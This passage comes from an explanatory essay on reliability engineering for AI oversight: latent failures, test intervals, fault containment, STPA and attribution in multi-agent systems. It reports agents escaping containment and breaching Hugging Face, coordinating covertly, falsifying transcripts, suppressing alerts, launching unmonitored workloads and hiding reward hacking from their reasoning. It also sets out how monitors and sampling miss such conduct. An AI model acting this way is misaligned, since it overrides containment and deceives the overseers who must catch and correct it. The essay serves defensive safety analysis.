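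Using separate teams is a good way to avoid shared administrators, but it does little to prevent mistakes caused by the difficulty of the problem itself, as Knight and Leveson's experiment with students showed. Ghanem makes a related criticism of IEEE 1012, an engineering standard that calls for technical, managerial and financial independence between developers and those who check their work. Two organisations could meet all three conditions and still use the same AI model. People can also lose their independence if they read an AI monitor's verdict before examining the evidence, because they may just repeat its mistake. Responders should therefore record their own view first, although this takes too long when an agent could do damage within seconds.

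Separation also means that the company pays for more staff and takes longer to make changes. Xing and Lin warn that teams working on different layers have to agree on their assumptions, and that rigid boundaries can hide dependencies. The best compromise is probably for the teams to maintain a shared map of what each layer relies on but keep their passwords, configuration systems and judgements separate.

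Xing and Lin also suggest saving computing power by running more checks when the risk is high and fewer when it is low. This is reasonable for most routine work, but it makes the system that rates the risk a shared cause of failure, because wrongly rating a task as safe removes all the extra checks at once. At least one protection against severe harm should therefore stay on regardless of the rating.

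## Failures that nobody notices

Most of the calculations for the coding agent assumed that the company knew which of its safeguards were working. A latent failure is one that has happened but that nobody has noticed. Safeguards are especially prone to latent failures because most of the time they aren't needed. If a backup stops saving data, nothing seems wrong until somebody needs the data, whereas an engine soon overheats if its cooling pump stops.

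### How a hidden failure uses up failure tolerance

In the customer records example, the company can lose either the database's refusal or the backup and still keep its records. Suppose the backup has been saving empty files since March. The database still refuses every bad command, so nobody has to restore anything and nobody finds out. In June the administrator mistakenly gives the agent permission to delete, and the next bad command destroys the records.

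The stack was built to survive one failure, and the failure in March left it unable to survive another, although the company would probably describe the incident as one mistake in June. Each hidden failure reduces by one the number of further failures a stack can survive. The failure tolerance shown on a diagram therefore holds only while every safeguard works. A safety case also has to explain how the company would discover that a safeguard had stopped working, and how soon.

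### How often to test

Engineers estimate the effect of a hidden failure from how often it happens and how often someone checks for it:

**average unavailability ≈ λT ÷ 2**

Here λ (lambda) is the number of silent failures per year and T is the time between tests, in years. We divide by two because a failure can happen at any moment between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. Unavailability is the share of time the safeguard doesn't work. If demands arrive at random times, it is also the probability of failure on demand.

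For a monitor that silently fails once a year on average, the result depends heavily on the interval:

| Time between tests | Average unavailability |
|---|---|
| One month | 0.04 |
| One day | 0.0014 |
| One hour | 0.00006 |

The formula is an approximation for test intervals much shorter than the usual time between failures. With a yearly test, it would give 0.5 for this monitor, but the exact figure is about 0.37.

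The coding agent's network isolation had an assumed failure probability of 0.01. If the isolation silently breaks once in ten years on average and staff test it yearly, it has an average probability of 0.05 of being broken at any given time, and the expected number of leaks is five times the company's target. The company would have to test it at least every 73 days to justify the figure of 0.01. A safety case that gives a failure probability for such a barrier should also state the test interval, because the probability is wrong if staff skip the tests.

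Running a test more often doesn't help find failures that the test can't detect. Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that automatic checks detect. Suppose a daily check detects 90% of the monitor's silent failures, and only a yearly inspection finds the rest. On average, a failure goes unnoticed for half the interval between tests, which is about 0.0014 years for the daily check and 0.5 years for the inspection. The average across all failures is 0.9 × 0.0014 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 0.051 years, which is worse than with a complete test once a month. Running the automatic check every hour would hardly change this average, because nearly all of it comes from failures the check misses.

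The timing of tests also matters when two monitors back each other up. If staff test both on the first day of each month, both are most likely to be broken on the last day. The average probability that both are down is then about 0.0023, a third more than the 0.0017 the company would get by multiplying the two averages. Testing the second monitor in the middle of the month instead reduces the figure to about 0.0014, at no extra cost.

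### Aviation's rule on latent failures

The FAA's 2024 rule *System Safety Assessments*, which also sets aviation's severity classes, has separate requirements for latent (hidden) failures that could combine with others to cause a hazardous or catastrophic condition. The manufacturer must eliminate these failures as far as practical and minimise the time that any that remain stay hidden.

The rule is stricter when only two failures are enough for a catastrophe and either could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer then has to show three things:

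1. Adding more fault tolerance is impractical.
2. Once any one hidden failure is present, the average probability of a catastrophe from all the single failures that could follow is no more than about one in 100,000 per flight hour.
3. The hidden failures that could combine with any particular visible failure have a total probability of no more than one in 1,000.

The usual limit of one catastrophe in a billion flight hours still applies, but the additional limits stop a manufacturer from meeting it with one excellent part and one poor one. Suppose a hidden failure is present on one flight in 100, and the visible failure that would then cause the accident happens once in ten million hours. The product is exactly one in a billion, but the design still breaks the third requirement because the aircraft would fly too often with only one more failure needed for a crash. If the hidden failure were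 present on one flight in 100,000 and the visible one happened once in 10,000 hours, the product would be the same, but the design would break the second requirement.

An AI company could test the monitor before each long run of an agent, as a crew checks an aircraft before each flight. If it also adopted the limit of one in 1,000, the monitor that fails once a year would need a complete test about every 17 hours. Testing software that often is practical, and much cheaper than grounding an aircraft.

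The second condition would be harder to satisfy, because it requires the rest of the stack to be reasonably safe without the broken layer. The coding agent would leak data about once a decade while its isolation was down. The company wants such a leak no more than once in 1,000 years, so the higher rate is hard to defend, even temporarily, unless the outage lasts only hours.

### Exchanging detection for redundancy

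IEC 61508, the standard behind the safety integrity levels, also lets designers make up for undetected failures with spare parts. It divides a component's failures into those that leave the system safe, those that are dangerous but that diagnostics detect, and those that are dangerous and undetected. The safe failure fraction is the share that falls into the first two groups. For complex components, whose behaviour under failure nobody can fully predict, the standard limits the level a designer can claim:

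| Safe failure fraction | No spare | One spare | Two spares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | Not allowed | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |
| 60% to below 90% | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
| 90% to below 99% | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
| 99% or more | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 4 |

Suppose that of every 100 failures of a monitoring server, 50 stop the agent, 35 raise an error and 15 are silent. The safe failure fraction is 85%, so the company needs a spare server to claim SIL 2. If better diagnostics reduced the silent failures to 8, the fraction would rise to 92% and the company could claim SIL 2 without the spare. It would still have to meet the separate target for the probability of failure.

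Adding safe failures raises the fraction, which is a well-known flaw of the measure. If the company altered the server so that it also stopped the agent 100 times for no good reason, 185 out of 200 failures would be safe or detected. The fraction would again exceed 90%, although there would still be 15 silent failures. A second problem for AI is that the table deals with random hardware failures, so the calculation leaves out a monitor that runs perfectly but classifies a data theft as routine. An AI company could therefore report a very high safe failure fraction for a monitor that misses half of all attacks.

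### Outages, misses and recognised tests

A monitoring layer can fail in at least three ways, and ordinary diagnostics find only the first.

| What goes wrong | What the record shows | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor stops running | An error, or missing entries | A regular automatic check |
| The monitor runs but misses misbehaviour | No alerts | A staged or independently discovered case |
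| The model recognises a test as a test | A test result that looks normal | A comparison with behaviour in real use |

A monitor outage is the easiest of these failures to handle. Another program can check every few seconds that the monitor responds, and cut off the agent's access if it doesn't. But the check has to cover the whole route from the monitor to a person. Zorz (2026), in *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, reports that the agent that misread an instruction about Slack suppressed OpenAI's alerts. The monitor kept recording its findings, but no human heard about them. A check of the monitor alone would have found nothing wrong. A better test is to plant a harmless staged event and confirm that the person on call receives the alert.

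Zorz also reports that agents that were themselves monitored had several times launched new workloads without monitoring. Under OpenAI's plans, each type of workload will need its own safety case for monitoring, and workloads that fall short will shut down automatically. This would turn a latent failure into a safe one, because a missing monitor would stop the work.

A monitor's output is the same when it misses misbehaviour as when there is none. Suppose a monitor raises 20 alerts in one month and two in the next, after a new round of training. The model could be misbehaving a tenth as often, or the monitor could be catching a tenth as much of the misbehaviour, and the alert count alone can't distinguish between the two.

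Developers normally train a model until its unwanted outputs disappear. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* points out that this result is ambiguous for scheming, in which a model hides its misalignment. The model may have stopped scheming, or it may only have become better at concealing it. Reading the model's written reasoning can help, but only as long as training puts no pressure on that reasoning.

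Training can easily create that pressure. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI has observed agents that kept exploiting flaws in their rewards while leaving this out of their reasoning. The company therefore leaves a training sample's reward unchanged when the sample triggers a misalignment monitor, so that the model gains nothing by hiding its misconduct from the monitor. But any reward the misconduct earned also stands. OpenAI accepts some risk of reinforcing bad behaviour to keep it visible, which seems the better choice as long as other parts of training discourage the behaviour.

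A test gives unreliable evidence if the model recognises it, because the model may behave differently in a test than in real use. OpenAI found that a model's belief about what a test is for helps explain the difference. The company also warns that more capable models are better at noticing inconsistent tool responses, synthetic data and obstacles that seem planted, so an environment that seemed realistic to one generation may be obviously artificial to the next.

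The test therefore loses its value even though its questions are the same, it runs without errors, and it produces a plausible score. Running it more often won't help. A test that the model always recognises may have a diagnostic coverage of zero in the unavailability formula, in which case 365 passes a year are no better than one. Developers have to check tests against observations from real use each time they introduce a more capable model.

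### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) explains that the company ran the evaluation without several of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The models escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

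At first sight OpenAI had all five layers of an oversight stack. During this evaluation they were in the following state:

| Layer | State in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Alignment | Failed: agents abandoned the intended task and looked for ways to cheat |
| Containment | Failed: agents got out through a shared service for installing software |
| Blocking safeguards | Absent: the usual filters and automatic review of risky actions were off |
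| Monitoring | Partly absent: security tools were running, but misalignment monitors were not |
| Human response | Failed: staff investigated an early alert and let the evaluation continue |

Diario TI (2026) reports the absence of the misalignment monitors in *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face*. A layer that the company has switched off for a particular run can't count towards failure tolerance in that run, however well it works elsewhere. If the agents' misbehaviour was the initiating event, containment was the main barrier left, and any other protection depended on people reacting correctly to security alerts.

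The missing layers might have helped. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that adding the instructions and software it uses in production could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside its task. The automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each recorded run that OpenAI tested. OpenAI ran these experiments with hindsight, as it did its replay of the incident.

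*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the clearest account of the incident's scale. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through the shared service and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 later took part in the attack. With so many participants, deciding which one caused the harm is a separate problem.

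A latent fault in the evaluation helped start all this. OpenAI's report found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some were probably impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. An agent with an impossible task could succeed only by cheating, and the model rarely gave up. The designers hadn't intended to set impossible tasks, and the evaluation produced scores as usual.

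METR's investigation is the best outside check on OpenAI's account, though a limited one. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, took no fee beyond free use of its models, and read OpenAI's data under an agreement that let the company redact non-public information. They say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately read. The two statements may refer to different records, but a safety case that relies on transcripts would have to establish whether they do.

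### Noticing and understanding

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. The last column shows the number of days from each chance to 20 July, when OpenAI found evidence connecting the agents to the breach.

| Date | What happened | Days left |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reached the internet, and an internal team noticed around then | 55 |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, but the staff on call advised that the evaluation didn't have to stop | 23 |
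| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken over the shared service, and shut it down | 15 |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resumed after repairs | 13 |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again | 12 |
| 11 July | The breach of Hugging Face began | 9 |
| 19 July | A security tool raised an alert about agents in OpenAI's own systems | 1 |

Metz and Stone emphasise the first of these dates in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise concludes that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts in its report that some signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

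The alert that finally exposed the agents concerned unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems. The next day, investigators connected that activity to the attack on Hugging Face, which Hugging Face had already announced. OpenAI had contacted the company on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data, without knowing that its agents were involved.

These dates suggest that faster detection alone would not have been enough. The alert on 27 June came within a day of the agents gaining administrator rights over the shared service, but OpenAI didn't shut the service down until eight days later. The unavailability formula can include such delays by adding the time R between detecting a failure and correcting it:

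**average unavailability ≈ λ × (T ÷ 2 + R)**

If a safeguard fails once a year, is tested daily and takes eight days to restore after a failure is detected, the fraction of time it is down is about 0.023, compared with 0.0014 if the response time is ignored. Testing every hour would reduce the fraction only to 0.022, while responding within a day would reduce it to 0.004.

The information also has to reach someone who can connect it with what others know. When OpenAI repaired the service in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet know about the message board or understand its significance. The repair closed the routes that responders had found, but agents found another way out within two days of the evaluations resuming. A repaired barrier should count as a working layer only after someone has tried to get through it again.

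### OpenAI's monitoring since July

OpenAI's expanded system, described in the first section, has performed well in the one real escape it has publicly reported. In September, a human review began 18 minutes after a model breached its isolation. The training pause that followed ended on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. In July, the comparable delay, from the agents' first internet access after the repairs to the decisive alert, was 11 days. This comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because the September escape involved one model in a run that OpenAI was already watching closely.

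The replay of the July incident, in which the alert came more than 30 hours before the breach, is harder to interpret. Diario TI points out that nobody outside OpenAI has published a validation. In OpenAI's timeline, agents reached the internet early on 8 July, about 76 hours before they first extracted confidential data from a Hugging Face server. An alert 30 to 40 hours before the breach would have come more than a day after the agents first reached the internet. The Tribune quotes OpenAI's belief that responders could have acted "well before our models were able to access external services", which is hard to reconcile with the timeline unless OpenAI is leaving out the earlier internet access.

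Monitoring coverage is now much wider. Diario TI reports that OpenAI monitors every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, and most workloads for somewhat less capable models. The company considers the less capable models less dangerous, which may be right, but a safety case for an unmonitored workload can't count monitoring among its safeguards.

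For frontier training runs and internal coding work, a reviewer model checks the agent at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to save space. A turn can be long, so OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. Misbehaviour would then wait about 15 minutes on average for its first check, by the same reasoning as in the unavailability formula. Where OpenAI has enabled paging, the most urgent security alerts typically reach staff within another 15 minutes, according to NDTV Profit. Half an hour is short compared with the days that OpenAI lost in July, but it is too long when an agent can do irreversible damage in seconds and only some critical alerts pause the work automatically.

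For some outside customers who use OpenAI's most capable models, monitoring doesn't routinely pass flagged cases to OpenAI's staff. Where the product supports it, the system pauses the conversation and asks the user to review what happened, and companies can send alerts to their own security teams. This makes the customer responsible for the human response. If a company leaves an agent running overnight and nobody reads the alerts, that layer of protection is missing even though it appears to be in place.

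OpenAI also tests its containment. *Managing frontier AI risk* describes teams of the company's strongest models that continuously try to reach the internet, escape security boundaries and contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. The interval between tests is therefore very short, but coverage depends on the testing models' skill, and a new model may find a route that its predecessors could not.

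### What a random sample can find

The first stage of OpenAI's monitoring uses small detectors that the company calls activation probes. Activity they don't flag would normally get no further review, so a miss at this stage would go unnoticed. OpenAI is still investigating whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. According to Diario TI, this is why the company also sends a random 5% of the unflagged activity to the reviewer model.

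If the probes miss *n* separate events, the probability that the sample includes at least one of them is:

**1 − 0.95ⁿ**

The probability that the company has reviewed at least one of the serious events the probes missed is 5% after one missed event, just over 50% after 14, and 95% after 59. If the probes missed one such event a month, reaching 95% would take almost five years.

A long episode of misbehaviour may improve these odds. If it spans 20 pieces of activity that the system samples separately, the chance of reviewing at least one is 64%. But this helps only if the misbehaviour is visible in a single piece. OpenAI has already encountered an agent whose individual steps looked acceptable although the whole sequence was not.

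Selecting an event for review also doesn't ensure that the reviewer recognises it. The number of missed events the company needs rises quickly if the reviewer overlooks some of them:

| Share of sampled events that the reviewer recognises | Missed events needed for a 95% chance of recognising one |
|---|---|
| All | 59 |
| Half | 119 |
| One in ten | 598 |
| None | No number is enough |

The case in the last row could happen, because a reviewer model that makes the same mistake as the agent about an action will approve that action every time it appears in the sample.

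Sampling is more useful for estimating how much the probes miss than for catching a particular event. Suppose a million pieces of activity pass the probes in a month, and the reviewer examines 50,000 of them and finds nothing wrong. If the reviewer recognises every problem it sees, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than about 60 problems passed the probes. That may be good enough for minor misconduct, but 59 undetected cases would be far too many if each could cause a catastrophe, and the company would have to reduce the number in some other way.

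Frontier training runs and internal coding work skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer, so this sample doesn't cover them. The equivalent precaution would be to give a random sample of what the reviewer clears to a person or system that relies on different evidence. OpenAI has part of the means to do this. NDTV Profit reports that a later stage of its system compares an agent's transcript with network logs and other records from outside the conversation. A network log can reveal a connection that the transcript omits. But that stage currently examines only cases that earlier stages have flagged, so it can't catch what they miss.

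Outside testers can look for blind spots that a company's own staff and models share. The Ukrainian outlet РБК-Украина (2026), in *ИИ может взломать систему изнутри*, reports that METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's safety systems for three weeks and found a number of weaknesses. OpenAI can now correct these weaknesses, which had been hidden until then, but a safety case should also assume that three weeks of testing missed others.

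## Failures that cannot be traced to a part

Once a company notices a failure, it has to find out which part of the system it came from. Engineers call this localisation, and mistakes in it can be deadly. In January 1989 a fan blade broke in the left engine of a British Midland Boeing 737, and smoke filled the cabin. On the earlier 737s the pilots knew, the cabin's ventilation depended on the right engine, so they concluded that the right engine was faulty. They shut it down and increased power on the left one, which then failed. The crash killed 47 people. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) recount it in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* and note that several instruments had correctly indicated the left engine.

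The pilots had two separate engines to choose between, but a large language model doesn't divide into parts that engineers can inspect, switch off or replace one at a time. This weakens any safety case that relies on tracing failures to their source.

### What a safety case uses localisation for

The safety case for the coding agent relies on localisation for three things:

- **Boundaries.** The company treats permissions, network isolation and monitoring as separate parts. This is only right if a defect in one of them stays there.
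- **Failure rates.** The company could divide monitoring's failures into missed detections (6% of attempts) and late responses (4%) because its records show whether an alert went out. Otherwise it wouldn't know whether to improve the detector or hire more responders.
- **Repairs.** If the agent's account has a permission it shouldn't have, the administrator can remove it, repeat the forbidden command and see the system refuse. The company then knows both that the repair worked and why.

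### Boundaries in conventional systems

Spacecraft engineers explicitly divide a system into fault-containment regions. *Failure-Tolerant Avionics for Crewed Space Systems* (Hodson, Loveless and colleagues, 2024) defines such a region as a group of components that share hardware, so that a single fault can affect all of them. Two flight computers on one power supply belong to the same region, but they form two regions if each has its own supply and they share no other hardware.

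*Fault containment* also has a stricter meaning. *Safety Critical Systems Can't Have Single Points of Failure* (2014) cites a definition by the engineer Lala in which a region is unaffected by faults outside it and doesn't cause faults there. If a region can produce wrong data, a separate region has to detect the error, because a faulty region can't be relied on to check itself.

Aircraft once had such boundaries almost by accident, because the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight management system each ran on their own computers and exchanged little except sensor and control data. As Rushby explains in *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures*, this kept faults from spreading. Newer aircraft run several functions on one shared computer, so designers have to rebuild the boundaries with hardware and software that keep the functions apart, which is called partitioning. In Rushby's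 *Partitioning and Protection*, one component is safely protected from another only if its safety properties hold whatever the other component does, so it is not enough to argue that the other component is unlikely to behave badly.

Hodson and colleagues don't usually count a data connection as shared hardware. That is reasonable for an altitude reading, which the receiving computer can compare with another sensor. It is much less safe to treat a connection between AI agents this way, because a message may contain an instruction or a plausible mistake that the receiving agent acts on. Two agents on separate servers are in different regions if the danger is a power cut, but they are in the same region if the danger is a false claim passed from one to the other, unless something independent checks the message.

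### Why a model has no internal boundaries

A neural network turns its input into an output using weights, numbers that set how strongly its artificial neurons influence one another. A large model has billions of weights, and training adjusts them together until the outputs improve. The same weights may help to write a polite email and a command that deletes customer records, so when the command is wrong, the company cannot trace the error to a line of code.

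Repairs are hard to verify for the same reason. Suppose the company retrains the customer records agent, repeats the trial of 2,000 tasks and sees no bad commands. If the true rate were still one in 500, there would be only about a 2% chance of this result, so the company has good evidence that the rate has fallen on these tasks. It still doesn't know whether training removed the cause or only changed the circumstances in which the agent makes the mistake. Retraining may also have changed behaviour that was satisfactory before. A programmer who corrects one line can usually show which other functions depend on it, but the company can't trace the effects of retraining in this way, so it has to test the whole model again.

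Designers of self-driving cars and similar machines can sometimes trace a failure to a step in the system's operation, even when they cannot trace it to a part. In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) divide an autonomous system's operation into sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. They analyse mistakes in the system's picture of the world separately from decisions that would be undesirable even if that picture were perfect. A car that fails to see a cyclist needs a different repair from one that sees the cyclist and pulls out anyway. In an agent based on a language model, one network usually does both the understanding and the deciding. The agent's written reasoning may suggest which step went wrong, but it can omit factors that affected the decision.

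### What researchers can locate inside a model

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal activity. By mid-2024, researchers had linked some concepts to particular groups of artificial neurons. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledged this progress but judged it "still some way from the understanding required for assurance".

AI companies have since put models' internal activity to practical use. For example, OpenAI's activation probes can flag the token at which something looks suspicious, so a reviewer doesn't have to read a long transcript from the beginning. A flag doesn't identify the weights responsible or the part of training that produced them. The absence of a flag also doesn't show that the model is sound, since the probes may miss unfamiliar kinds of misalignment.

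To locate a fault well enough for a safety case, a developer would have to show more than a correlation. Suppose a group of neurons is active whenever the coding agent attempts a leak, and switching the group off reduces the attempts from ten a year to one. If the other safeguards performed as before, leaks would also become ten times rarer. But the remaining attempt shows that the model can attempt a leak without those neurons, and the developer doesn't know how many other mechanisms could lead to one. The developer would also have to find out what else the neurons do, because switching them off might impair something useful, such as the agent's ability to recognise confidential data.

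Interpretability can therefore provide evidence for a safety case without supplying the boundaries between parts that the case needs. A developer who finds and suppresses a harmful pattern may reasonably claim a lower rate of initiating events if tests support that claim, but shouldn't treat the suppressed pattern and the rest of the model as two independent parts.

### Harm when every part works

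Some failures happen without any part being faulty. Suppose the company asks its agent to delete customer records that staff have marked as duplicates. The database accepts deletions from authorised accounts, the backup keeps copies for 30 days, and a manager reviews the deletions every 90 days. The sales department, which uses the word "duplicate" differently, starts marking customers who have two accounts. The agent follows its instructions, the database accepts the commands, and the backup discards its copies on schedule. The manager notices two months later, when the records can no longer be recovered.

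Every component met its specification, but the company may take 90 days to notice a mistake that it can reverse for only 30. A fault tree that contained only failures of parts would leave this accident out, and a calculation of failure tolerance would overstate how safe the records were. Keeping backups longer or reviewing deletions sooner would solve the problem.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has long argued that safety analysis must deal with accidents that cannot be traced to a failed part. In her view, people and machines have to keep the whole system within safe limits, and harm follows when that control is inadequate, whether or not anything has broken. Some aircraft, for example, run many separately developed programs on a shared computer. Fleming and Leveson report that designers and certifiers have found it very difficult to predict how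 these programs will behave together, and that hazard analysis based on faults is of limited help.

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applies Leveson's approach to frontier AI. STPA, or systems-theoretic process analysis, has four stages:

1. Identify the losses that matter and the hazardous states that could lead to them.
2. Map who or what controls each process, which commands they give and what feedback they receive. A controller can be a person, a team, a program or an AI agent.
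3. Ask of every command whether it could be dangerous if nobody gave it, if someone gave it wrongly, if it came at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or if it lasted too long or too short a time.
4. Work out why each of these might happen.

In the duplicate records example, an analyst would ask what happens if the command to restore the backup comes too late, and would find the mismatch between 30 and 90 days without having to imagine a broken component.

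Mylius analysed a published sketch of a safety case for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and has access to confidential code. He examined one of 18 hazards in detail and found technical, human and organisational causes, several of which could occur even when processes ran as designed. For example, security staff might lack the authority to enforce a shutdown that conflicts with a research deadline, or nothing might confirm that a command had taken effect, and a list of defective components would include neither problem.

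This demonstration doesn't measure how many hazards STPA finds. Mylius selected four dangerous commands for illustration, the original sketch didn't aim to be exhaustive, and he accepts that other systematic methods might produce similar results. The best practical evidence he cites is a Google pilot on the reliability of its services. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is a good result for a small amount of work, although analyzing an AI company's whole oversight stack would be a larger job.

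STPA also doesn't produce the failure rates that layer of protection analysis needs. AI developers should use STPA before they calculate anything, to find accidents that their fault trees omit. They should then decide which of those accidents they can estimate the likelihood of and which they have to prevent by design.

### Which agent made the decisive mistake

It can also be hard to attribute a failure when several agents work together. Suppose one agent plans a piece of work, a second writes the code and a third checks it. The planner misreads the request, the programmer implements the mistaken plan faithfully, and the checker approves the result. The company still has to decide which agent caused the failure, even though it has a complete record of all three.

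*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) turned this question into a benchmark. A language model receives the original request and the record of a failed task, and has to name the responsible agent and the step at which the decisive error occurred. The researchers note that people need considerable effort to do this themselves, because the errors are often subtle. They proposed three ways of asking the model:

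- Give it the whole record at once.
- Show it one step at a time and ask whether that step contains a mistake.
- Ask which half of the record contains the mistake, then divide that half again, and continue until one step remains.

The decisive error is hard to find in a long record. Suppose it is at step 50, and a model that reads one step at a time wrongly flags 2% of sound steps. If these mistakes are independent, the model has only a 37% chance of reaching step 50 without having already flagged a sound step. Repeatedly halving the record takes fewer judgements, just seven for 128 steps, but all seven must be right. If each is independently right 90% of the time, the model finds the correct step in fewer than half of cases. Reading the whole record at once avoids both problems but requires the model to pick out one step from mostly irrelevant material.

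These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that a safety case shouldn't depend on automated attribution unless the developer has measured its accuracy on records as long as those from the developer's own system. If the attribution were wrong, the developer would repair the wrong agent and leave the real cause in place, much as the pilots of the 737 shut down the working engine.

More accurate models still would not trace every failure to a single decisive error. If correcting any one of the planner, the programmer or the checker would have prevented the failure, choosing which of them to blame is arbitrary. The choice becomes even more arbitrary when hundreds of agents take part, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

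Companies can make failures easier to trace. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) recommends that every agent have its own cryptographic identity and that agents never share credentials. Otherwise, a log may show that an account deleted some records but not which of twenty agents was using the account. Bloomfield and Rushby add that designers may have to treat logging as a critical function, since investigators need it after a failure. Their example is Horizon, the British Post Office's computer system, whose failures were hard to demonstrate conclusively. An agent that can edit its own log makes failures harder to locate, even if the log never affects the agent's work.

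### How the rule determines the cause

Telukunta and colleagues also give a clear example of how a rule can determine where failures appear to come from. They collected 62 public incidents involving AI agents and assigned each to one of four levels: the individual agent, the group of agents, human supervision, and operations, which covers matters such as deployment and monitoring. They call these levels layers, but they are not individual safeguards like the layers of an oversight stack. When several levels contributed to an incident, they assigned it to the earliest level that would have interrupted it if that level had worked correctly, and recorded the others as secondary.

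| Level | Incidents assigned to it | Incidents in which it was involved |
|---|---|---|
| Individual agent | 52 | 53 |
| Group of agents | 7 | 17 |
| Human supervision | 2 | 43 |
| Operations | 1 | 49 |

Of the 62 incidents, 51 involved more than one level. The researchers assigned 52 incidents to the individual agent, but 36 of those also involved human supervision, 43 also involved operations and 10 also involved the group of agents. Reading only the first column of figures would therefore wrongly suggest that agents' own controls caused almost everything and that human supervision hardly mattered.

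If the researchers had assigned each incident to the *last* level involved instead of the first, operations would have received 49 incidents instead of one. The individual agent would have kept at most 11, because only 11 incidents involved a single level. Neither rule is wrong, but the first-level rule favours the safeguard that could have acted earliest, while the last-level rule favours the one that had the last opportunity. Telukunta and colleagues had expected more incidents at the levels of groups and supervision, and they explain that their rule pushes incidents towards the individual agent by construction.

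The figures for involvement are shaky. AI models coded the cases, and the first author settled their disagreements. When a second company's model repeated the work, its agreement with the first on the main assignments was 0.643, on a scale where zero is chance and one is perfect. Most of the disagreements between the two were over whether a case belonged in the study at all. On the secondary levels, however, their answers overlapped by an average of only 0.173, where one means identical answers. The researchers also have an interest in finding several levels involved, since they propose a framework built around all four. In addition, spectacular failures are more likely to be reported publicly than quiet ones. The exact counts therefore deserve little weight, but the effect of the rule doesn't depend on them.

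A developer who wants to use incident records in a safety case should list, for each incident, every safeguard that could have stopped it but didn't. An analyst can turn such a list into a minimal cut set and check whether the fault tree already contains it. Recording only a single root cause discards most of this information. It can also mislead management, because a company that followed the first column would spend nearly its whole safety budget on the agents' own controls.

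### The argument from understanding

If nobody can trace failures to parts inside a model, a safety case might have to avoid relying on the model at all. Bloomfield and Rushby make the most thorough argument for this position, which they call the dependability perspective. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A system that could do severe harm must fail extremely rarely.
2. Testing alone can't show that it will.
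3. Confidence therefore has to come from knowing how the system works, what its hazards are and why the design controls them. For the critical parts, this understanding must be nearly complete.
4. Developers produce machine-learning components by experimental training and don't know their complete behaviour.
5. Assurance against severe harm must therefore rest on other parts of the system.

The third step is the most controversial. People trust human pilots and surgeons without anything close to a full understanding of their brains. Bloomfield and Rushby answer by distinguishing trust in a friend from trust in an institution such as the postal service. We can predict a friend fairly well because we are human too and know the friend's background and motives. Language models talk like people, which encourages the same sort of trust, but nobody has the same grounds for it. This is a good answer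 for new models, which may share human language without sharing human limits. It would be weaker for a model that had been in use for decades and had a record like a profession's, but developers replace their models far too often for that.

A rival approach, which Bloomfield and Rushby call the trustworthiness perspective, seeks assurance in the AI component itself. McDermid and colleagues, for example, describe a process for specifying what a machine-learning component must do, checking its training data, and using the results to build a safety case that forms part of the whole system's case. They agree that engineers must still look for single points of failure, and that an analysis of failing parts must now include errors such as misclassification. Bloomfield and Rushby welcome this work and see the two approaches as ends of a spectrum. They also accept that many uses of AI need less assurance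 than an aircraft does.

Part of their case looks dated, but the argument doesn't depend on it. In July 2024, they described language models as generally having no model of the world, although they allowed that implicit ones might emerge. Readers who have since watched agents complete long technical projects may doubt that description. But a highly competent model that nobody understands poses the same problem for assurance as an incompetent one, and can do more damage.

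### Treating the whole model as one part

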